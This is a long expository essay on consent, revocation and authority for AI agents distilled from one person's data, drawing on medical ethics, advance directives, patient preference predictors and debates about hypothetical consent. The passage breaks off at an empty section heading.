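# Consent and revocation when a person's values are distilled into an AI agent

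## What is distilled, and what a person consents to

A distilled agent is an AI system built from one person's data to reproduce that person's judgments. The data may be interviews, survey answers, private messages or a record of past choices. The system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Distilled agents are also called digital twins, AI clones or digital duplicates. Engineers also use "distillation" to mean compressing a large model into a smaller one. The person whose values the agent imitates, and on whose behalf it acts, is the principal, a term from the law of agency.

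People already use such agents at work and at home. Market researchers ask them survey questions, and *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who gave one her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice. These agents differ from an ordinary AI assistant that remembers its user's preferences. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) distinguishes a personalized agent, which is a tool customized for someone, from a personal agent, which replicates that person's voice and reasoning. An agent that tells a hospital what its user would say about a ventilator raises many more new questions about consent than an assistant that books aisle seats because its user likes them, and the answers depend partly on what the agent contains.

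### Four ways to build one

The easiest method is for the builder to put a profile of the person in the model's prompt, the text the model receives before each question, with an instruction to answer as that person would. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the digital twins' profiles ranged from demographics alone to a full log of a participant's answers, and the instruction was to use the data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Wellyanto and colleagues report that earlier teams pasted in two hours of interview transcript or the raw text of a 500-question survey. A profile mostly contains answers. It includes the person's reasons only where an interviewer asked for them, and it loses their manner of speech wherever a summary replaces their own words.

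Ten years of messages make an unwieldy prompt, so other builders keep the records in a store and use software to retrieve the few relevant to each question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares the two methods. Its plain profile contains 34 background facts and a summary of the respondent's earlier answers. The retrieval versions add the earlier answers closest to the new question, measured either by shared words or by embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, built a store with three levels. A model condensed conversations into memories, grouped related memories, and drew general patterns from the groups. For each question, a second model picked the relevant patterns, looked through the memories beneath them, and passed on at most seven. A store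 holds opinions the person expressed, with any reasons they gave, but nothing on subjects they never discussed.

A third method changes the model itself. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and learns a small correction for one person. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, up to a scaling constant, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The builder keeps r small so that there are few new numbers to learn. With r = 4, a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which holds 16 million numbers, needs only 32,000 new ones. Shi and colleagues gave the model a conversation up to some point and trained the correction to bring the model's reply closer to the person's real one. The computing cost less than five dollars.

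These extra weights seem to pick up manner of speech more than opinion. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on one volunteer's ten-year message archive. Extra weights helped most in everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, retrieval helped most on questions of opinion, and combinations did best overall. These results may not hold for other people, since there was only one volunteer. Asked about favorite films and shows, the version with extra weights named mysteries and science fiction, while the retrieval version, built from the same archive, named action and fantasy, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. This is a problem for consent, because permission to build "an agent from my messages" doesn't specify which version will be built, and the version that sounds most like the person may misrepresent their opinions.

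The last method blends many people's data into shared weights. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a line of research that trains models on large collections of human answers instead of supplying one person's history with each question. Such a model learns patterns across people, so it still needs some description of a particular person in the prompt to represent them. Each contributor's data only slightly shifts weights that everyone else's data also shapes, which complicates any later request to remove one person's data.

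### The judgment and the value behind it

Joan Petrie, an invented person, owns two bakeries. Her messages show that she has twice refused knee surgery. She may have refused because she dreads general anesthesia, or because both dates fell in December, when the bakeries earn most of their money. An agent can match her record under either explanation, because both predict the same refusals. The explanations predict different answers only when a surgeon offers her an operation in February under general anesthesia, and her record does not show which answer she would give.

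*Discerning What Matters* (2025) illustrates the general point with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would say it understood mathematics. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object on similar grounds to tests of moral competence that score a model's verdicts and neglect its reasoning. Asking Joan's agent for its reasons is of limited help, because its reply too is a prediction of the reasons Joan would give. Joan can also notice that she has been misapplying a value, or decide that it was never worth much, and a record of her choices cannot do either for her.

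The record may also misrepresent what a person valued in the first place. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical designer, Maya, whose twin infers her values from work emails she wrote to her superiors under time pressure. The twin may learn how she behaves at work when she has little choice, rather than what she values.

For some purposes this gap doesn't matter. A survey firm, for example, wants Joan's answer about packaging and doesn't need the value behind it. The gap matters more when a question is less like anything in her data and when a wrong answer could do more harm.

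### Three acts that need permission

Authorization, the principal's grant of permission, can cover building the agent, consulting it, or letting it act with effect. Suppose Joan gives a company nine years of messages, her order books and three long interviews, which permits it to build the agent. A market-research firm then asks the agent survey questions, and later, when Joan is too ill to speak, her doctors ask it which treatment she would prefer. Both are consultations, because someone uses the output as evidence and a person still decides. The agent then signs a twelve-month flour contract, and Joan owes a mill money. This is acting with effect, because it changes her legal position without a further decision by any person.

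An agent built for one of these uses can easily be put to another because the software need not change. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications, at first to help him write drafts. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the results impressed him so much that he let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees. Nobody exceeded Allaire's permission, because he made that decision himself, but a vendor who did the same with Joan's agent would have exceeded hers.

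Bonagiri and colleagues want fresh permission at each such step. They grade agents by authority. A low-authority agent only suggests, a medium-authority agent carries out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and a high-authority agent can commit to decisions, spend money or disclose information. They argue that Maya's twin should not move from drafting her emails to accepting contracts without separate authorization. European data protection law already has a similar rule. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) cites the passage of the General Data Protection Regulation that requires consent to each purpose when data is processed for several.

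In a hospital, the distinction between consulting an agent and letting it act is less firm in practice than on paper. Another of Bonagiri and colleagues' invented cases concerns Diego, a psychiatric patient whose clinic simulates his reactions before changing his treatment. The simulation has little formal authority but great influence, because the clinicians rely on it. Joan's doctors would likewise be letting her agent decide if they looked no further once it had answered.

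Building the agent raises a separate problem, because half of Joan's messages came from other people and she cannot consent for them. Shi and colleagues used only conversations in which the other party had consented. Commercial products have been less careful. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when one company connected its assistant to personal message archives, the strongest public objection was that the correspondents had never agreed.

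### Consenting to judgments nobody has made yet

Medical ethics has worked out the conditions of valid consent in more detail than any other field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent requires decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made), adequate information, and freedom from coercion. A person also consents to an act "under a certain description", so a man who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose.

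Joan's capacity to consent is not much of a problem on the day she signs up, though she may have lost it by the day her doctors consult the agent. Whether her consent is voluntary depends on who is asking. An employer who wants a twin of every worker puts pressure on all of them, so Bonagiri and colleagues ask whether people can decline without losing access to work, care or public services. The harder problems are how informed Joan can be and what she is consenting to, because she must agree now to judgments that nobody has made yet.

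Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can consent to the first use of their data, but not meaningfully to the many outputs it makes possible. In their example, a voice actor permits the use of recordings for audiobooks, and the same trained model could then produce political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice.

If *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) is right, that argument proves too much. People often delegate choices, such as when they ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant, and nobody thinks this reduces their autonomy. Delegation requires a different kind of information. The person needs to know how the chooser will decide, including the values and aims that will guide the choice, but doesn't need to know what the choice will be.

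The reply only partly helps Joan. She need not foresee the flour contract, but she does need to know how the agent will choose. She can't learn that from a matrix of extra weights, so she can only try the agent on sample cases and look at the answers. A written profile is better because she can read it, but she still can't tell from it how the model will apply it. If the company later swaps the underlying model for a newer one, a different model will be applying the same profile. Sheehan and colleagues were also writing about medical research databases, where a governance process run by people backs the delegated choice. Joan's agent may have no such process.

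The scope of the permission also matters. Research ethics distinguishes broad consent, which sets limits and provides oversight, from blanket consent, which does neither. Even broad consent can become outdated. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* notes that in Europe it can last up to 30 years, long enough for laws and research values to change radically. Permission to buy flour from three named mills below a set price is broad, while permission to sign whatever Joan would have signed is close to carte blanche, which bioethicists usually frown upon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent. According to the same entry, it is easier to accept a patient telling the doctor to decide unless the patient asks for control back. This arrangement works only while the patient is able to ask.

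If a vendor asks the agent whether Joan would agree to some new use, a yes is at best hypothetical consent, a prediction of what she would say. The prediction also comes from the same system that the vendor may not have her permission to use in this way.

### Revocation, update and lapse

Revocation is the principal's withdrawal of all or part of an authorization. For example, Joan may forbid contracts but let the surveys continue. An update changes the agent to match her present values and leaves the authorization in force. An authorization lapses when its term runs out or a condition fails, without anyone withdrawing it.

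Suppose Joan turns vegan and wants no more butter in her bakeries. She might ask the company to correct the agent, forbid it to sign anything until she has checked it, or let a one-year permission expire. The company should leave that choice to her and not treat every complaint as a request for an updated agent. She may no longer want an agent to represent her at all, and she needs no reason to revoke her consent.

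How hard an agent is to update depends on how it was built. If it uses a profile, somebody edits a sentence. A store keeps the old butter orders beside the new message, and a search may fetch either. Extra weights need another round of training, and shared weights need one that involves everybody's contribution. None of these updates guarantees that the old data is gone, and revoking permission does not by itself erase a file or a weight. Bonagiri and colleagues would give the person powers to inspect, correct, suspend and revoke, and to retire a model that is out of date.

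### When the principal can no longer decide

All of these powers depend on Joan being able to use them. Medicine has long dealt with people who cannot make their own decisions, mainly through advance directives and surrogates. In an advance directive, a person who is still capable records instructions or names a decision-maker. A surrogate is a human being who decides for someone who lacks capacity.

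The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order of standards for deciding on behalf of a patient who lacks capacity. The surrogate first follows any instructions the patient left. If there are none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided if they had capacity. The surrogate uses the best interests standard, choosing what is good for the patient, only if too little is known of the patient's wishes and values or the patient never had capacity. The order rests on the idea that respecting a patient's autonomy matters more than doing them good, and that others can still respect it by reconstructing the choice the patient would have made.

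A distilled agent fits awkwardly into this scheme. Some bioethicists would use one for substituted judgment, as a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), a proposed language model adapted to one patient's data. But it also resembles a directive because it is based on what the patient said and did while capable. Wrigley observes in *Consent for others* that directives are static, and their wording can be too specific to cover the case that arises or too general to apply. This is one reason for the growing use of human proxies, who can respond to change. Like a proxy, an agent can answer questions Joan never foresaw, but its data may be as old as any directive. It also has no information about how she seems today unless somebody supplies it.

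The orthodox order was developed for patients who had lost consciousness and so had no present wishes that could conflict with their past ones. It is harder to apply to patients with dementia, who can have such wishes. The encyclopedia describes a woman who prized her intellect and had declared that she did not want her life prolonged if she developed dementia. Once ill, she no longer cares about that and enjoys music and gardening. An agent built from data that predates her illness would favor her earlier wishes, and the more faithful it was, the more firmly it would contradict her present ones.

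There are five competing views on what authority such an agent could have. According to one, permission given earlier is enough, because a capable person has the right to settle what happens to them later, a right philosophers call precedent autonomy. Joan may therefore appoint an agent for the time when she lacks capacity, and only she can dismiss it, and only while she has capacity. Critics of prediction reply that a prediction of Joan's decision cannot replace a decision by Joan. She may let people build and consult the agent, but her consent does not make its output her choice, and she can withdraw only her permission to use her data and consult the agent.

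Those who give the present person the last word would let Joan overrule the agent even after she has lost much of her capacity, so withdrawing authority would take less capacity than granting it. Defenders of self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, would let a person ask others to override their own later refusal. Joan could then grant an authority that survives her objection, and somebody would have to judge whether this was the objection she had in mind. The remaining view borrows from the law of agency. Joan's agent may do only what she lists, its authority expires unless she renews it, and she can end it at any time, though a mill with good reason to think the agent still spoke for her may hold her to the contract.

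## The view that permission given earlier is enough

The best-known argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) and concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order and did not appear to remember anyone's name. Yet Andrew Firlik, a medical student who met her, thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known, as Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives*. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now needed such treatment. He concluded that her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

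Few people who authorize a distilled agent would ask for anything as hard to accept as letting a capable person's earlier decision settle what happens to a later self who is awake and content. Joan Petrie, the baker, might only want her doctors to consult her agent while she is unconscious after an accident. If an earlier decision can settle the harder case, it can presumably also settle who or what speaks for someone who has no present view.

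### Why Margo's earlier choice would govern

In an earlier article, *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asked why anyone should respect a choice that looks bad for the person making it. One answer, which he called the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. On that view, Margo's directive would count for little, because she signed it before she had lived with dementia and could hardly have known what would be good for her then. But Dworkin thought the evidentiary view also failed for adults without dementia. They are allowed to smoke even if they agree that smoking is bad for them, and to turn down medical treatment so that someone in greater need can have it.

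Dworkin preferred the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it makes people responsible for shaping their lives according to their own character and convictions. Many people use this freedom inconsistently but keep it as long as they have the capacity for it. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity. Margo can still want things, but she can no longer weigh a wish against an idea of her life as a whole, so in Dworkin's view her wishes lack the authority of a capable adult's. The directive was her last decision on the matter while she still had that capacity.

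Dworkin had a broad capacity in mind. Someone who can no longer run a complicated business may still be able to decide whether to stay at home or enter an institution, and Dworkin did not think that failing at one such task deprived a person of autonomy. His argument would therefore not let Joan's agent overrule her merely because she could no longer follow a surgeon's account of the risks.

Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, the doctors should give him the blood, because he is entitled to change his decision. Suppose instead that the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and that he begs for blood but will be appalled, once he recovers, to have received it. Dworkin thought that giving him the blood would then violate his autonomy.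 The cases differ because a deranged man cannot revoke a decision he made when he was capable. His later regret does not explain the difference, since the doctors should obey him when he is in his right mind even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow.

A past decision therefore stands, even against the patient's present wishes, unless the patient changed their mind while still capable of running their own life. Dworkin admitted that this has "austere consequences". Doctors may be unable to refuse a patient who pleads to live, and they may have good reasons to give in, but he thought doing so would go against the patient's autonomy.

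In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argued that Margo's best interests and her autonomy both favor following the directive, even though treating her might seem kinder. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a sailor who wants his wooden boat preserved. Somebody can preserve it for his sake after he dies, whereas there is no point in giving a woman the dolls she loved as a child if she no longer enjoys them. Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, and her wish to avoid a life with dementia is a critical one. Dworkin held that this wish was still hers, and still the more important of the two, after she could no longer understand it.

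Dresser, Jaworska and Carter all give more weight to the Margo who exists now. In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein objects instead that respecting people's autonomy means honoring the desires they have, and that a person with severe dementia may have lost the desires behind her directive. John K. Davis, a philosopher who defends precedent autonomy, has a reply. Old desires usually seem irrelevant because newer ones have replaced them, as when someone who once wanted to attend every Red Sox game now prefers to spend time with family. A person with severe dementia may have no competent desire about her treatment, so nothing has replaced the old one.

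Vogelstein objects, but only for the relatively small proportion of patients who have really lost their earlier desires. An unconscious or delirious patient usually still has them, and he agrees that doctors should follow that patient's directive. Permission given in advance is much easier to defend for these patients than for Margo.

### Deciding who decides

Dworkin held that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision, made with the patient's present circumstances in mind. This requirement seems at first to rule out distilled agents. In one American case, a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's care by arguing that he had been a vital man who loved physical activity, and so would not have wished to live without it. Dworkin regarded this as speculation, which may help show what is in a patient's best interests but can't replace a decision the patient never made. An agent's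 answer about whether a patient would want a ventilator looks like the same kind of speculation.

The case for the agent therefore has to rest on Joan's decision to appoint it. Suppose she writes that if she cannot speak, her doctors should ask the agent and follow its answer unless her sister objects. She has then actually decided how others will choose her treatment in those circumstances, but not which treatment they will choose. People already do this when they name a human proxy without listing any treatments.

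*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing one, like making a promise, is an act that changes what other people ought to do. Joan's appointment of the agent is such an act, but the agent's later answer about the ventilator is only evidence. If her doctors follow that answer and it is wrong, they will have respected her choice of how the decision should be made and still given her a treatment she would have refused. The same happens when a human proxy guesses wrong.

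### How the P4 would work

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) sets out a much-discussed proposal for a medical agent, the P4. It begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She wrote no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her by tube. Relatives in this position often guess badly, and many find the responsibility distressing.

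Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed surveying the public about hypothetical treatments and predicting S's preference from the answers of people of similar age and background. Critics objected that such a prediction has nothing to do with S's own values or reasons. Rid and Wendler later joined Earp in proposing a personalized predictor that would use S's own data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the personalized version as well, but still treats the lack of connection to S's values and reasons as a key limitation of the older one.

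Its builders would start with what she wrote, such as emails, blog posts and social media, and with her past treatment decisions. If she had allowed her doctors to record their conversations with her, the builders could add the transcripts. Ideally she would also have answered questions about hypothetical treatments while she was well, or worked through forced choices designed to bring out values she could not easily put into words. If she had left few of these records, her relatives could answer questions about her, and the builders could start from a model trained on population surveys.

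They would then fine-tune a language model, that is, train it further on S's material. They can give some records more weight by training the model on them more often, so that a medical questionnaire counts for more than a shopping history. If S had asked them to leave out posts more than ten years old because these no longer reflected her values, they should do so.

When a decision came up, the doctors would ask the model which treatment S would want and how she would want others to decide, for instance how far to involve her family. They would also ask how certain and how strong each preference was. S might care more about keeping her parents involved than about the feeding tube.

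The model's predictions would only be advisory, and Earp and colleagues would let relatives with legal authority decide how to use them. The group worries that a language model's weak guesses sound as confident as its strong ones, so they want each prediction to come with an indication of its uncertainty and the statements behind it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, gives the example of an email from 1990. A man writes to a friend whose father can't communicate after a stroke, and adds that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The man's family can look up the email and judge how seriously he meant it. At the time of the reply, the group had not finished building a P4, though another team had made an early prototype with different methods.

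### Whose permission counts

Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance whether they want a P4, what data should go into it, and how much weight its predictions should have against the judgment of relatives. A person who answers these questions has authorized others to build the agent and use it within the limits she set.

For patients who never answered these questions, the 2024 proposal lists four options. Doctors could ask a surrogate for consent, use only public information that data protection law does not restrict, go ahead without consent, or not use a P4. The proposal favors none of these and recommends following local law and ethical standards for now. By 2026, Earp and colleagues were somewhat more cautious. They still mention surrogate consent and public data as alternatives, but conclude that the first P4s should have explicit consent, from the patient or a proxy, for each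 type of data.

Dworkin's argument supports only permission that S herself gave. If her husband consents in her place, no one is honoring a decision she made, and he must guess whether she would have wanted a predictor before it can help him guess which treatment she would have wanted. Using a predictor may still be sensible, because a rough idea of a patient's wishes is better than none, especially when there are no relatives to ask. But that reason concerns accuracy, and it doesn't give the agent any authority from her. Public data is an even weaker basis for claiming her permission. S may have published a blog post about a film, but she did not thereby agree that doctors could consult it when deciding about her feeding tube.

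Even clear permission may have little effect on what surrogates decide. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the previous three years. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors, provided they made surrogates' guesses more accurate. But a major theme was that surrogates should choose how to make the decision, including whether to consult a predictor, regardless of what the patient would have preferred. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before anyone had proposed the P4.

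Earp and colleagues are not entirely firm on this point either. In 2024 they left room for binding instructions from the patient, but in the reply they write that if the patient is known to have wanted a P4, using it should be "the presumptive option", which a determined relative could presumably set aside. On Dworkin's view, a husband who ignored S's instructions because he disliked computers would violate her autonomy.

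### An agent that drafts the directive

Some critics ask why anyone should build a P4 when people could simply write down what they want. Mertes, for example, compares the advance directive to a simple hammer that would have done the job more efficiently. Earp and colleagues answer that health systems have promoted directives for decades with limited success. Most people never complete one, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation that arises. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning, in which patients discuss and record their wishes, influences decisions at the end of life. The need for some guide to patients' wishes is large, because in studies reported by Funer and Hempeler, a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked capacity when doctors needed a key decision.

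Directives also go out of date. One may be many years old by the time doctors read it, whereas a P4 could include data from the patient's last weeks or months. Recent data helps accuracy, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who relies on precedent autonomy. Joan may already have been confused when she wrote her last messages, and Dworkin would give the wishes in them no authority over her earlier decisions. Even while she is well, an agent that keeps learning from her messages will change its answers without her having decided anything, whereas a directive keeps the instructions she gave.

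Ballantyne and Style, commenting on the 2024 proposal, suggested a way to combine the two. While the person is still capable, the agent fills in a draft directive with its predictions, and she then approves or edits it, with her family's help if she wants it. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea in their reply, and Milian and Bhattacharyya have suggested something similar.

Joan's draft might state that she would accept a ventilator for two weeks, that she would refuse any operation under general anesthesia, and that she wants her sister consulted. She might cross out the second item and explain that she turned down knee surgery only because both dates fell in December. Once she signs, the remaining items are her own decisions, which satisfies Dworkin's condition. Funer and Hempeler prefer expressed wishes to inferred ones partly because expressed wishes are better evidence and partly because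 expressing them is an act of self-determination. A signed draft has both advantages. Joan also learns something about how the agent decides, because she can compare its answers with her own when she already knows what she wants.

The value of Joan's signature depends on how carefully she reads the draft. If she approves forty fluent predictions in five minutes, she may only have accepted the defaults. The draft also covers only the questions somebody thought to include. Joan can appoint the agent to answer the others, and she has had a chance to correct it, but its answers will again be predictions.

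### Predicting choices and predicting values

Joan would probably assume that a P4 predicts what she would choose, and the 2024 proposal often describes it that way. Schwan, another commentator, asked whether a P4 should instead identify the option that best fits a person's values and fundamental commitments, and Earp and colleagues agreed in their reply. For example, they would give intravenous drugs to a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have stopped her from consenting even when she was capable. They would also discount choices that come from weakness of will or a passing emotional state.

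The example is persuasive partly because it is easy. An unconscious patient won't feel the needle, and she might well have agreed to it if asked beforehand. Joan's case could be harder. Suppose she did refuse knee surgery because she dreads general anesthesia, and a fall has now broken her hip and left her too confused to decide about an operation. An agent that predicts choices would predict that she would refuse. An agent that predicts values might predict that she would accept, because the bakeries matter more to her than almost anything and she can't run them from a bed. To reach that answer, it must treat her dread as an irrational fear rather than a conviction about what she is willing to undergo. If her messages don't show which it is, the agent's designers will in effect have made that judgment for her.

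*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the question a surrogate using substituted judgment must answer from the claim that it is right to act on the answer. Earp and colleagues changed the question by agreeing with Schwan, and this change makes a P4 harder to test. The established method, which they endorse in the same reply, is to ask capable people what they would choose in hypothetical cases and compare their answers with the predictions. An agent that correctly discounted a fear of needles would score worse on this test whenever the fearful person said no. To test for values, researchers would have to ask people which of their own choices they stand by on reflection, and reflecting might change some of the answers.

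The change also fits badly with Dworkin's account of autonomy. His account lets capable people act against their own convictions, so his Jehovah's Witness gets the transfusion if he begs for it while competent. The point of autonomy, he wrote, is not to let others make for someone "a life they think most consistent in ideal or character". While Joan is capable, she may refuse the hip operation out of dread alone, and her doctors must accept her refusal. Once she loses capacity, a values-predicting agent could advise them to operate.

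If Joan had refused the operation in a written directive, the directive would normally govern, because a P4 is meant for cases where sufficient instructions are missing. Oddly, her doctors would then have to respect a fear she had written down but could override the same fear if the agent only predicted it. The difference is defensible, since a written refusal is a decision and a prediction is only evidence of one. But if the agent has no decision from Joan about the operation, its authority depends entirely on what she agreed to when she appointed it.

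Joan could knowingly appoint an agent that may overrule her own likely choice. Investors do something similar when they tell an adviser to ignore them if they panic when the market falls. Under Sheehan and colleagues' standard for delegated choices, Joan must at least know that the agent looks for her deeper values and may depart from what she would say. If the company told her only that the agent predicts her choices, she has not consented to an agent that may overrule them.

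She should also see sample cases in which her likely choice conflicts with her values, and mark which of her reactions the agent should discount. She might tell it to ignore her fear of needles but respect her dread of anesthesia. The agent could still go against what she would have said, but for reasons she had chosen. If she only permits it to follow her deeper values, its designers decide which of her fears are irrational, and it is hard to see how she could know what she had agreed to.

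## The view that a prediction cannot stand in for a decision

Suppose Joan's agent predicts her perfectly. On Friday it predicts that she will sign a twelve-month flour contract on Monday, and the mill, trusting this, delivers the first sacks on Saturday with a bill. Joan has not bought any flour, because she hasn't signed yet and is still free to refuse. Critics of prediction think doctors who act on an agent's forecast of her treatment choice are in much the same position as the mill. The forecast may be a good reason to choose one treatment over another, but it isn't a choice Joan made, and greater accuracy would not make it one.

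### What hypothetical consent can do

An agent that reports "Joan would have agreed" is reporting hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given under conditions that did not hold. Ronald Dworkin, who defended Margo's directive, also famously criticized this idea. The philosopher John Rawls had defended his principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the objection to consent. Consenting means using a power, and a power has its effect only when somebody uses it.

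Enoch also considers the worry that hypothetical consent is superfluous. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, and that wish alone seems to justify the transfusion. If so, Joan's doctors could skip the agent's verdict and weigh her reasons directly. Enoch replies that the patient might agree because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and that the doctors need not care which. The fact that she would have agreed, for whatever reason, may be what makes the transfusion permissible.

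Enoch's main evidence comes from imagined patients who need transfusions. A Christian Scientist would refuse one because of her faith, and an anxious man would refuse because he fears needles. If both arrive unconscious, neither has refused, though both would have. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the anxious man. He is unsure about the Christian Scientist but confident that treating her is at least more troubling, because she identifies with her faith, while the man may regard his fear as something to overcome. Earp and colleagues cite this discussion when they argue that a P4 should discount a morbid fear of needles.

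Enoch explains the difference by separating two things that people want from autonomy. Nonalienation means living by commitments one identifies with, and sovereignty means having the last word on certain matters. In his example, a daughter who worries about her father's health refuses to pass him the salt even after he insists. She threatens none of his deep commitments, but she still offends against his autonomy, because whether to salt his dinner was his decision. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty.

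While Joan can speak, she decides whether to sign a contract or have an operation, so a report that she would have agreed is no substitute for asking her. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent someone taking it without asking. Joan has the same reason to resent a vendor who asks the agent for permission instead of asking her. Enoch thinks that once she is unconscious, sovereignty no longer matters in the same way, but her deep commitments can still count for or against a treatment. The agent's report then has moral weight only if it is correct and concerns those commitments.

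This account leaves some cases open. Enoch imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, if conscious, would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. An agent that predicts choices would report consent, but one that predicts values would report refusal, and Enoch admits he is unsure of the right answer.

### Whether autonomy lies in the deciding

Annoni (2024) raises a more sweeping objection in *It is not about autonomy*, arguing that delivering the right treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy. In his view, autonomy requires people to take part in making their own decisions, and an incapacitated patient makes none. A surrogate who picks the treatment the patient would have picked is therefore not respecting a decision she made.

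Annoni supports this with an argument about placebos, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues restate and answer in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025). If matching a patient's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, it should be enough for capable patients too. A doctor could then secretly give a capable patient a placebo, reasonably assuming she would prefer it, and claim to have respected her autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that a capable patient's present choice has priority and that deceiving her undermines it. For patients who can no longer choose, they defend the orthodox order of standards. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that a decision guided by the patient's own values shows more respect than one based only on what others think is good for her.

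They add that Annoni's standard would condemn practices that bioethicists generally accept, including advance directives, broad consent to research, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. But the first three all begin with something the patient did. Emergency treatment requires no such act, but doctors give it to strangers whose values they don't know, so it hardly shows that predicting someone's values respects her autonomy. Annoni has since restated his standard in a way that allows advance directives. As Beatrice Marchegiani quotes him in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, what matters is that the patient's preferences "were directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination".

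Annoni thinks predictors may still be worth developing because they honor a patient's unique identity or ease the burden on surrogates. Earp and colleagues share those aims and concede that a P4 does not replicate full autonomous decision-making, so the two sides differ mainly over whether to call the result respect for autonomy. The label matters because the orthodox order of standards ranks autonomy above the patient's good. If following a prediction only honors Joan's identity, her doctors can weigh that against the chance that an operation would help her, but if following it respects her autonomy, the prediction would normally take priority.

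### Whether respect requires the patient's reasons

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) assume that respecting a patient requires understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences. People gain this understanding through relationships with her and knowledge of her life story, and Starke and Jox argue that a P4 could not gain it. According to Earp and colleagues' summary, Gligorov and Randall's *Respect for Autonomy Requires a Mental Model* makes the related claim that a good prediction requires reconstructing the patient's beliefs, desires and fears and how they affect one another, which data about her preferences will not provide.

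In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues answered an older form of this objection. If a surrogate correctly passes on what a patient recently told her he wanted, but doesn't know why he wants it, few people would say that she has failed to respect him. It therefore seems unfair to ask more of a P4. Patients also often struggle to explain their preferences to doctors. In the later reply, Earp and colleagues add that a language model can at least produce statements of reasons, which people can check.

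The surrogate in this example only repeats what the patient has already said he wants, so she doesn't need to understand his reasons. But an agent would be most useful on questions its principal never discussed, and there the right prediction can depend entirely on the principal's reasons, as with Joan's refusals of knee surgery.

This makes reasons important for accuracy, but Starke and Jox also claim that a correct prediction made without any grasp of the patient's reasons would fail to respect her. Doctors accept a capable patient's refusal without demanding her reasons, and it seems odd to ask more of a prediction than of the decision it predicts. A critic can answer that when a capable patient refuses, doctors must stop because she has refused. When there has been no refusal, their only reason to act on the prediction is that it follows from what she cared about, so somebody has to check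 that it does. Joan's sister could do this, since she can judge whether the agent's answer makes sense for the woman she knew.

### Common opinion in a personal voice

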